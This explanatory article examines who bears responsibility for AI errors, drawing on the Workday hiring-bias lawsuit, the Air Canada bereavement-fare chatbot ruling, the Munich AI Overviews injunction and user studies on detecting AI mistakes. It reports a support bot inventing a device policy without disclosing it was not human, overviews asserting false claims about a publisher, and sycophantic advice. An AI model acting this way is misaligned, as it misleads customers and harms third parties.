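Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used its software. He says they all turned him down and that the software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. His main legal theory is disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a marked disadvantage without good reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

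A long run of rejections is hard to interpret by itself. If a fair process gave an applicant a 2% chance of success with each application, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of 100 rejections in a row would be

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

If each application had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of 100 straight rejections would be about 0.6%. But applicants don't know their actual chance of success, and rejections that share a cause, such as a weak résumé, are not independent. Proving bias requires data on many applicants, which normally only employers and their suppliers have.

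A lawsuit can force companies to disclose such information, which is how Workday's description of Candidate Skills Match became public. But an applicant must first suspect that software was involved. Experts told Reuters that this may be one reason there are few such lawsuits, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

Workday argued early on that it wasn't the employer, but the court accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court reasoned that employers had plausibly handed Workday some of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim together. This meant they could be notified of the case, but she did not rule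 that Workday had discriminated against them. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

The case has lost some government support. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, backed Mobley earlier in the case. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to stop using the disparate impact theory in its enforcement, but Mobley's private lawsuit has continued.

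In March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants in this way, HR Dive reports. In July, she refused to let the company appeal that question before the case ended, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On June 22, the judge allowed claims under California law to go ahead, even for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly runs the software from its California headquarters. She also let one applicant argue that the tools use signs of illness, such as medical leave, to screen people out, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the applicant had not sought permission to add it.

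Workday says that the allegations are false and that its technology considers only qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability. But software that never sees an applicant's health records can still disadvantage people who have been ill if it marks applicants down for gaps in employment. Evidence would be needed to show that Workday's tools do this, and no court has yet found that they discriminate.

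The main dispute is now over the evidence. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group of older applicants and to reject separate requests for class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which could cover millions of people. The company argues that recruiters at each employer made the decisions, that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it, and that no evidence shows its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. Bot Mutiny points out that the filings don't show whether the software scored any particular applicant.

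To belong to the group, applicants must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, which they can't learn from a rejection. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the group, each of the 15,000 people would have to pursue the age claim individually.

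## Wrong answers from company chatbots, and who is expected to check

Unlike job applicants, customers can read what the software tells them and save a copy. But if the answer is wrong, someone still has to bear the loss, and the company and the customer may each argue that the other should have checked. A few courts and tribunals have ruled on such disputes, and have had to decide how much ordinary people should know about the ways these systems fail.

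### Moffatt's bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's discounts for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes part of the reply. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could still get the lower fare if they applied "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

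This was wrong. The same reply linked the words "bereavement fares" to a page titled "Bereavement travel", which said the airline did not accept such requests once the trip was over.

Moffatt booked the outward flight that day for 794.98 Canadian dollars and, five days later, booked the return flight for $845.38. Moffatt also phoned the airline on the first day to ask about the size of the discount, and an employee said that each flight would cost about $380. The evidence does not show that the employee said anything about when to apply for the discount.

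People often advise anyone unsure about an AI's answer to talk to a human, and Moffatt did. It didn't help, apparently because the call was about the price. The chatbot had already given a clear answer about the deadline, and people tend to ask about things they don't know yet.

Moffatt applied for the discount on November 17 and exchanged emails with the airline over the following months. In February 2023, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An airline representative admitted that it contained "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada did not pay the difference. It offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

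The first application was submitted one day before the return flight, so the request for that ticket may have been on time even under the webpage's rule. The decision does not discuss this.

### What Moffatt had to prove

Moffatt had no lawyer, and one of Air Canada's employees represented the airline. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, relied on written evidence and held no oral hearing. He treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they lose money by relying on. Moffatt had to show that each of these was more likely than not:

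1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. That reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer of the airline. Its webpage showed that the chatbot's answer was inaccurate, and Rivers also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He did not say what reasonable care would have involved, such as how often a company should test its chatbot or compare its answers with the published policy.

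Most of the argument was about whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. Air Canada said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the webpage was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know that only the webpage was accurate.

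A customer who clicked the link would have found two contradictory statements by the same company, with no indication of which was out of date. Many people would probably have guessed that the policy page was right because it looked more official, but they would have had to ask the airline to be sure.

Clicking would still have been sensible. For a customer, a check is worth making if the chance of an error multiplied by the likely loss is greater than the cost of checking. Suppose 2% of such answers are wrong and a wrong one costs the customer $650, roughly what Moffatt lost. The expected loss is

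0.02 × $650 = $13

which justifies a minute's reading. Rivers did not decide that checking was pointless. He decided that Air Canada couldn't escape liability because a customer hadn't done it.

It also makes sense to expect more of the company than of the customer. An employee can correct a wrong answer once for everyone, while customers have to check one at a time, and most of them will be checking answers that were right. If 1,000 customers each spent five minutes checking, that would add up to about 83 hours. The argument is strongest for a chatbot with fixed answers. A language model can word every reply differently and go wrong only occasionally, so nobody can proofread its answers in advance. But the company can at least test it on many questions and compare the replies with its own rules, which customers can't do.

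For the last element, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. He thought this fitted Moffatt's behaviour, which included asking about the discount before booking and applying for it promptly.

### The airline's other defences, and the award

Air Canada also argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is his interpretation, not a quotation from the airline. In his view, the chatbot was simply part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

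The airline's third defence relied on its tariff, the document that sets out its contract terms. The airline described the terms but did not provide a copy, so Rivers rejected the defence for lack of proof. He therefore never had to decide whether a company can use its terms to stop customers from relying on its chatbot. In an email exchange among legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Low (2024) asked what the terms were and whether they would survive scrutiny if used against a consumer. In the same exchange, Steve Hedley called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

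Business Law Today also notes that this was not a court decision, so courts do not have to follow it. A better prepared company might also have done better. But Barry Sookman (2024) describes the result as an incremental development from earlier law on companies' liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

Moffatt had asked for $880. Rivers reduced this to $650.88 because the $380 fares did not include taxes and airport charges. Adding $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees brought the total award to $812.02.

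The award should have been slightly higher, because two of the sums in the decision are wrong.

| | Total in the decision | Correct total from the same figures |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid for both flights | $1,630.36 | $1,640.36 |
| Outward flight with the discount | $474.23 | $464.23 |
| Both flights with the discount | $979.48 | $969.48 |
| Difference owed to Moffatt | $650.88 | $670.88 |

Moffatt had added up the ticket prices correctly, and Rivers replaced the right figure with a wrong one. The $20 hardly matters, but the mistakes, like a chatbot's plausible wrong number, are hard to notice because the totals look about right and few readers add them up again.

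### What kind of chatbot it was

People often cite *Moffatt* as a warning about AI. Business Law Today, for example, calls it a reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do. But the decision doesn't establish that Air Canada's chatbot used a language model. The airline provided no information about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers described chatbots only in general terms, as automated systems that respond to what a person types.

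The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The reply could have been fixed text that an employee had written badly or forgotten to change, rather than a hallucination, so the case is poor evidence of how often language models invent company policies. It made no difference to Rivers whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary webpage. It made little difference to Moffatt either, since a customer can't tell from one wrong sentence what kind of software produced it.

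### Cursor's invented policy

Unlike Moffatt, customers of Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, had no link they could click to find the right rule. In April 2025, some found that the program logged them out when they switched between computers. When they contacted customer support, a reply signed "Sam" said the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy, Fortune reports. eWeek quotes the email as saying that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

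Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was a support bot. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, co-founder Michael Truell apologized and blamed the episode on an AI hallucination and a bug in how the software managed login sessions.

This kind of error is hard to detect because a company makes its own rules. Readers can check a false claim about heartburn against what they already know about it, but they can't work out from general knowledge how many computers Cursor allows. Device limits are fairly common in software, and security is a believable reason for one. Searching Cursor's website wouldn't have settled the matter either, because the email described the policy as new, so it might not have been posted yet.

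The invented rule also fit what customers had just seen, since they really had been logged out. A customer who tested it by opening Cursor on another computer might well have been logged out again, which would have seemed to confirm the false answer.

These customers were programmers who paid for an AI product, so they were probably more aware than most people that language models make things up. But that awareness helps only if they know a language model wrote the message. The programmer who received the email didn't know that Sam wasn't human, according to dev.ua, and other users took the reply as official confirmation once it appeared on Reddit.

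Fortune describes a wave of subscription cancellations, while dev.ua mentions only several users who announced they were cancelling, so the damage is hard to judge. About three hours after the post, a Cursor representative wrote on Reddit that the policy didn't exist and that an AI support bot had written the reply.

The correction came quickly because a customer had complained in public, where the company's employees could see it. Someone who accepted the same email and stopped using a second computer would have had no reason to write back.

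### Google's defence that users know AI can err

A publishing house and one of its subsidiaries asked a Munich court for an order against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. Although the case concerned a search engine rather than customer service, the court had to consider Google's argument that people already know better than to trust AI.

In January 2026, someone searched for the publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed typical features of the alleged scam, including subscription traps and frequent name changes, and included advice on what to do. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that warned about a different company and did not mention the publisher.

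The publishers complained on February 2. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days after the complaint, a search still produced a similar overview. Google asked for more information on February 24. By the time the court ruled, the overviews had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

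On May 28, 2026, a Munich regional court ordered Google not to repeat most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). Under German law, a court can order someone who directly interferes with another's rights to stop, even if they were not at fault. The publishers, who weren't asking for damages, therefore didn't have to show that Google had been careless, as Moffatt had to show of Air Canada.

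Google compared the overview to ordinary search results. German courts generally hold a search engine responsible for other people's webpages only after someone has alerted it to an obvious violation. But the Munich judges found that the overview was Google's own statement, because it had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could also have checked the overview against the pages it was based on without contacting anyone.

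The judges added that the publishers would otherwise have had little protection, because they couldn't sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the false claims. PPC Land counts this among the three main grounds of the judgment.

Google's lawyers also argued that users could check the links and generally knew they needed to, because nobody should blindly trust information from AI. The court was willing to assume this was true, but held that people remain responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper front pages, because many people read a headline without opening the paper.

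The court also objected that users had no particular reason to check the overview, because it made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. It added that if everyone had to treat the overviews as unreliable and read all the linked pages, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

People's behavior fits the court's view better than Google's, since few of the chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's survey said they had cross-checked health information. People may know that AI makes mistakes and still not look for one in the answer they are reading. Checking would have been unusually easy here, because anyone who opened the first source could have seen that it was about another company. But readers had to suspect a problem before they would open it, and a link can make an answer look already checked.

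Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability far from ordinary. The theory may not last, because the order is an interim injunction, which gives quick protection without finally settling the dispute, and Google was set to appeal in June, according to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its overviews are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web. However, the court had found that some of the claims in the overviews did not appear there.

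In its defense, Google showed the court negative reviews in which customers complained about unhelpful service and about paying for subscriptions they did not receive. An overview that reported only these complaints would have been much harder to challenge.

### When people bring their own chatbot

In two Australian disputes, the duty to check fell on the person who used the AI. In one, from 2025, a man named Deysel used ChatGPT to prepare a claim that he brought against the company Electra Lift before the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Deputy President Slevin found that the application did not address what Deysel needed to prove. HR Leader reports that Slevin saw "no basis" for ChatGPT's advice and called the proceedings "hopeless".

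ChatGPT had also told Deysel to consult a lawyer or a union representative. He did not, and Slevin held this against him, writing that the case showed the "obvious danger" of relying on AI for legal advice. Rivers had found no reason why Moffatt should have distrusted Air Canada's chatbot.

According to Mondaq, Deysel filed his claim almost 900 days after a 21-day time limit had passed, with no exceptional circumstances to excuse the delay. ChatGPT's bad advice may have encouraged him to bring a claim that would have failed anyway, wasting his time as well as the commission's and Electra Lift's.

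Carter Newell's *The Chatbot Made Me Do It* describes a 2026 workers' compensation dispute in New South Wales that involved undisclosed AI use and citations of nonexistent cases. The party that used the AI was again responsible for checking what it produced. The law firm sees the case as a lesson for lawyers and for people who represent themselves in any Australian court or tribunal.

Deysel's position differed from that of an airline's customer, although these outcomes may seem hard on people without legal training, especially after *Moffatt*. He put a general chatbot's output before a tribunal as his own case, and others had to spend time answering it. Air Canada and Google also put software's output before other people, whereas Moffatt only read an answer and acted on it.

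| Dispute | Who supplied the tool | Who relied on it | Who was harmed | Who was held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Air Canada | Its customer | The customer | Air Canada |
| Cursor | Cursor | Its customers | The customers and Cursor | Nobody, as there was no ruling |
| Munich | Google | People using its search engine | Publishers named in the answer | Google, provisionally |
| Deysel | OpenAI, which wasn't a party | The man bringing the claim | He, Electra Lift and the commission | The man bringing the claim |

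The rulings come from three countries and different areas of law, so they don't establish a single rule, but they suggest that it matters a great deal whose chatbot gives the answer. Suppose Moffatt had asked ChatGPT about Air Canada's fares and got the same false answer. Air Canada would have made no false statement, so the claim against it would have failed. To win a claim against OpenAI, Moffatt would have had to show that the company owed a duty of care over another company's prices, and that it was reasonable to rely on ChatGPT when the airline's own website was available, both of which would have been hard to prove.

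Moffatt would have lost the same amount of money, and the answer would have been just as believable. A customer who doesn't know about this difference might see no reason to prefer the company's own chatbot or to keep a screenshot of its answer. Moffatt's screenshot was important evidence because a chatbot can give a different answer the next day.

### How much a warning counts

Business Law Today advises companies to warn consumers about the limits of their AI tools, but how much legal protection this would give is uncertain. Rivers had no such warning to consider. He reasoned that Moffatt had no way to know which part of the website was accurate. A notice beside the answer saying that only the policy page was binding would have given Moffatt a way to know. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would be a weaker defence, because the customer still wouldn't know which answer to doubt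 or where to find the right one.

A warning to users is even less relevant when the harm falls on someone else. The Munich publishers could lose business because of the overview even if they never read it, and they could not protect themselves by being careful. The court noted that nothing in the overview hinted it might be unreliable, so a prominent warning might have weakened one of the court's arguments. But it would not obviously have changed the principle that speakers are responsible for their false statements even if readers can check them.

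Warnings count most against people like Deysel, who received specific advice about whom to consult, ignored it and then involved others in the result.

The experiments on medical answers gave little sign that general warnings help people find errors, which is also a practical reason not to give such warnings too much legal weight. If a standard notice were enough to defeat a claim like Moffatt's, customers would bear more of the losses without becoming much better at avoiding them.

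Holding companies liable also has drawbacks. A cautious company might make its chatbot answer every question with a link to the terms and conditions, and customers would lose many quick, correct answers. Google told the Munich court that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search engines, but the court found that Google had given no support for this claim.

The opposite problem seems more likely in customer service, because most losses are too small to pursue. Moffatt waited 15 months from the first flight to the decision. Suppose that only one in 50 customers misled in this way went to a tribunal and won the same $812. The company would pay an average of

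$812 ÷ 50 ≈ $16

for each customer it had misled, while each of those customers would have lost about $650. A company that considered only this cost would have little reason to test its chatbot properly.

The same selection effect makes court cases a poor guide to how often chatbots mislead customers. A dispute reaches a tribunal only if the customer discovers the error, has kept evidence and thinks the money is worth the trouble.

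### New York City's proposed rules

Regulators can set requirements that don't depend on a customer bringing a claim. On October 20, 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules for automated customer service, which the city's administration calls the first of their kind in the country. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that companies would have to disclose that they use such a system and let customers talk to a person instead. The system would also have to provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner", without repeatedly sending customers to menus that don't answer their questions or giving irrelevant or incorrect information.

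New York City's proposal covers phone menus as well as chatbots. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that failing to tell consumers clearly, at the start, that they aren't dealing with a human would be a deceptive trade practice.

Much of the concern behind the rules is about customers who can't get help at all. Samuel Levine, the department's commissioner, said that companies had "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints, stymie refunds", and that AI could make things worse. Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026), a statement by a campaign group, says that the city cited the group's research with Columbia Law School and was moving to ban "doom loops", in which customers repeat the same steps without reaching anyone who can help.

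Disclosure would have been most useful to Cursor's customers. If the email had said that a bot wrote it, at least some of these programmers would probably have wondered whether the policy was real. Disclosure would have helped Moffatt less, because both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, and Moffatt relied on the answer anyway.

The right to reach a human has a similar limit. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, reports that companies would have to connect people to an employee quickly if a chatbot can't do what they ask. That helps customers who know they are stuck, but someone who has just received a clear, false answer has no reason to ask for an employee. The company may even record the conversation as a success.

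Only the requirement about incorrect information would protect customers who don't notice the mistake. How much it would protect them depends on whether a single wrong answer breaks the rule or only a pattern of them does, and on whether inspectors look for errors themselves. If the city waits for complaints, it will hear mainly from people who already know the answer was wrong.

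## Whether explanations and lessons help people find AI errors

New York's proposed rules and the rulings against companies mostly help people who already know that an answer was wrong. Explanations of how a system reached its answer, or lessons on where it tends to fail, could help people notice errors in the first place. When researchers tested these approaches, people often became more trusting or more suspicious, but only sometimes got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

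### The calibration gap

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it calculates a probability for each option. Researchers can read these probabilities as the model's confidence, but users normally see only its words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared the two. Steyvers's university, UC Irvine (2025), announced its publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025.

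In the study, 301 people in the United States each read 40 AI answers, most with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions on subjects such as physics and history, while GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. For the trivia, the researchers measured the model's confidence by asking it whether its own answer was true and taking the probability it gave to "true". In the paper's illustration, a model chose a wrong answer with 46% confidence, and a person who read its explanation was 95% sure the answer was right.

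To calculate calibration error, the researchers sorted the answers into groups by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right, and averaged the differences:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share right|)

calibration gap = people's calibration error − the model's calibration error

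Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and both the model's confidence and people's estimates fall into two groups.

| Whose confidence | Answers in the group | Average confidence | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, high | 50 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Model, low | 50 | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| People, high | 80 | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| People, low | 20 | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

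The model's calibration error is 10 points and people's is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 10 = 22 points, so the calibration gap is 12 points.

In the study, people's calibration error was much larger than the model's for all three models. On the exam questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimate. To cover the full range of model confidence, the researchers included many questions that were hard for the models. The models got only 50% to 63% right, which is lower than people used to a more reliable chatbot would have expected.

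Good calibration doesn't guarantee error detection, so Steyvers and colleagues also measured how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would produce 50%. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of pairs, compared with about 60% for people who read the standard explanations.

### Longer answers and honest wording

In a second round, 179 of the participants read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and certainty. Some began "I am sure", others "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Some gave full reasons, some short ones, and some none.

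People understood the wording and lowered their estimates when the model said it was unsure. But they also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, which were no more accurate. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, a difference that could easily be chance.

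The researchers then used their existing ratings to examine what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" when the model had low confidence in its answer. In this selection, the calibration gap narrowed for all three models, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. Across the exam experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer to the same questions was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if you don't have a better one. Outside the experiment, a patient who doubted an answer could phone a doctor and a customer could check the policy page, so honest wording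 might help more there.

### Explanations with a step missing

Many chatbots now show the reasoning behind an answer, which should give readers more chances to catch mistakes. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 Americans. Each saw one picture of a social situation, a short description, an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, but in others the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

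Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system on seven-point scales. The researchers counted reliance or trust as misplaced if someone reported no error and rated either agreement or trust at 5 or higher. The paper reports two sets of results for this measure.

| Explanation | People who reported an error | Misplaced reliance or trust, main results | Misplaced reliance or trust, appendix |
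|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | – | – |
| Missing step | 39% | 27.5% | 35% to 42% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 14.5% | 11% to 14% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 13% | 9% to 12% |

The last two columns are shares of everyone who saw that kind of error, including those who spotted it. The appendix gives separate figures for right and wrong verdicts, but that can't explain the discrepancy, because 27.5% is below both 35% and 42% and so can't be their average. The appendix also reports margins of error of about 6 points for omissions, which would require about 260 people per group, but the study had about 100. The lower figures are probably safer to use. With either set of figures, omissions led to at least about twice as much misplaced reliance as the other errors.

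On the main figures, this is almost entirely because more people missed the omission (about 61%) than the contradiction (about 31%). Among those who missed the error, similar shares reported high agreement or trust, at 45% for the omission and 47% for the contradiction.

Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented object, but they can't notice a missing step unless they know what should have been there. People also fill in steps that seem too obvious to mention, so some participants may have noticed a missing step and thought it harmless.

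AI models had the same difficulty. An AI checker given the same general question as people found 31% of the omissions. When Park and colleagues defined the three kinds of error, it found 79% without raising more false alarms. When they told it to look for missing premises, it found 90% but also objected to half of the sound explanations. Asking "what has this left out?" might help human readers too, though it might also lead them to object to more sound explanations. The researchers tested it only on AI.

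People seem to have judged the reasoning partly by whether they liked the conclusion. When the reasoning was sound, 4% reported an error if the verdict matched the label in the researchers' dataset, compared with 27% if it didn't. People also reported errors less often in confidently worded explanations (41%) than in hedged ones (50%), although their agreement and trust hardly changed. Those averages include the sound explanations, so the confident tone may have prevented some false alarms as well as some correct reports of errors.

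Moral judgments are an unusual test because readers can't look up the answer, but *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar problem with an AI whose advice was right 75% of the time. When participants got more detailed advice with explanations, they accepted 77.4% of the right advice, up from 67.8%, but rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice, down from 43.8%. Because most of the advice was right, they made the correct choice more often overall, 66.9% of the time compared with 61.8%. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same acceptance and rejection rates would have led to about 56% correct choices with either kind of advice. The explanations had made people more willing to agree, which helps only when the AI is usually right.

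Sources may help people find AI errors more than explanations do. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. A source lets readers check the answer against something the model didn't write, if they open it.

### Teaching people a model's weak spots

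A lesson can warn people about an AI's errors before they ask it a question. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people about GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, but they did no better on exam questions with its help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tried to find out why.

To find a model's weak spots, researchers give it many questions with known answers, group the questions by subject or skill, and look for groups with a lot of errors. Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide whether a group is worth teaching:

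coverage = the model's errors in the group ÷ all its errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

If a model makes 100 errors in total and 20 of them fall in a group of 60 questions, the group's coverage is 20% and its error ratio (wrong answers divided by right answers) is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. The researchers used 0.5 as their cutoff, so the model gets at least one in three questions wrong in any group that meets it. Both measures matter because a group such as "complex problem solving" might cover most of a model's errors but also include so many right answers that avoiding the model for the whole group would be wasteful.

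One of the paper's examples is "linear equations in one variable", such as 3x + 5 = 20. If a model often fails on these, the lesson is to avoid using the model for them. This pattern can be taught because a student can recognize such an equation without being able to solve it.

The earlier lesson failed even though the AI's errors followed patterns. On a set of health questions, two subjects accounted for 37% of GPT-3.5's errors, and on a set of school mathematics problems, five skills accounted for 38%. The lesson failed partly because Mozannar's software described these patterns poorly. Stringham and colleagues rated how well its descriptions matched the known patterns on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average never exceeded 3.25. It described abstract algebra as "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which could apply to many other kinds of exam questions. Asking GPT-4o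 what the failed questions had in common usually worked better.

The earlier study also judged the lesson by how many questions people got right with the AI's help. But someone can learn that a model is bad at algebra and still copy its answer because they are worse at algebra themselves. Steyvers's participants were limited in the same way. Stringham and colleagues therefore proposed measuring whether people can predict when the model will fail, without having to answer the question themselves.

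Twenty people looked at 20 questions before and after a lesson and said whether they would use the AI for each. Eighteen of them improved. People without graduate training in computer science gained about 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those with it. The lesson used Mozannar's original descriptions, so people learned something even from vague patterns, and the old measure had not detected that learning.

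However, the results varied a lot by subject. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios. The lesson had said, correctly, that the model did well on sociology, and participants apparently thought that this covered moral questions too, so they trusted the model's answers to them.

This is weak evidence that teaching would help the public. The study had no comparison group, and participants saw the same questions twice. Some of the gain may also have come from learning how the test worked. For example, the score rose from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the patterns, where the expected response was apparently "uncertain". The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried six people from Prolific, but trusted only two to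 have understood the task.

### Courses that test behaviour

Most AI literacy courses teach general lessons, such as how chatbots work and why they make things up. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year high school students to read a text of this kind or not. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text did not significantly change that rate. The text's main measurable effect was underreliance, as students who read it ignored more of the correct suggestions.

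General warnings can backfire in the same way. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes experiments in which people classified images with the help of an AI whose advice got steadily worse. Urging them to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to harm it. People given a general warning still have to work out which advice to doubt, whereas people in the earlier experiments with misleading assistants learned this from the correct answers they saw after each conversation.

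*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) tested a lesson about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to go along with what the user already thinks. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival and discussed the ranking with an assistant. The lesson had no detectable effect on the accuracy of their final rankings. The assistant's advice tended to be worse when it repeated more of the user's own mistakes. This suggests that errors are also hard to catch because a user's mistake, repeated as advice, looks like independent confirmation.

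The most encouraging result comes from a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who didn't. In the workshop, pupils learned why chatbots go wrong and practised predicting whether a prompt (the text a user types) would get a good answer, judging the reply and trying again. Two days later, both groups used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt they could use, but half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

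| Behaviour | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average score on the problems (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The pupils who had attended the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Unlike the students in Puppart and Aru's trial, they became warier mainly of wrong answers. They had practised the same kind of judgment on other subjects, which may explain the difference.

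But the school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they might have done worse. The gain was about one point in 20, and nobody knows whether any of it lasted beyond two days.

People who ask a chatbot more follow-up questions don't always judge its answers better. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people working with a chatbot that gave them planted false information. Some of the people who relied on the chatbot most hesitated and questioned it, then accepted the false information anyway. A second answer from the same chatbot is weak evidence that the first was right. People who relied on it less tended to read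 the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted.

Teaching people which questions are risky to ask AI may be easier than teaching them to spot wrong answers. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without a university education a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT for health advice. Both made people less inclined to ask it about higher-risk problems, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, without putting them off asking about lower-risk ones. The study measured only intentions, though, and ChatGPT might have answered some of the higher-risk questions well.

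Courses that encourage doubt can also address the wrong problem. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a study of students taking quizzes with ChatGPT, found 46 attempts in which students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, and 14 in which they were misled by an incorrect one. The second number may be low because ChatGPT was rarely wrong, but teaching these students to be more suspicious of it would probably have lowered their marks.

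### Feeling skilled and being skilled

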